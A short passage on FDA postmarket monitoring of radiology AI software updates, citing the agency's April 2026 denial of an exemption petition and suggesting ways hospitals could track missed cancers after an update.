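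The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor their devices after an update. But when it refused the petition on radiology software in April 2026, it cited the limitations of monitoring devices already on the market, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. A hospital could run the regular software tests that a 2026 editorial on mammography recommended. It could also record its readers' decisions before and after the update and compare how often they miss the cancers that only the old version marked.
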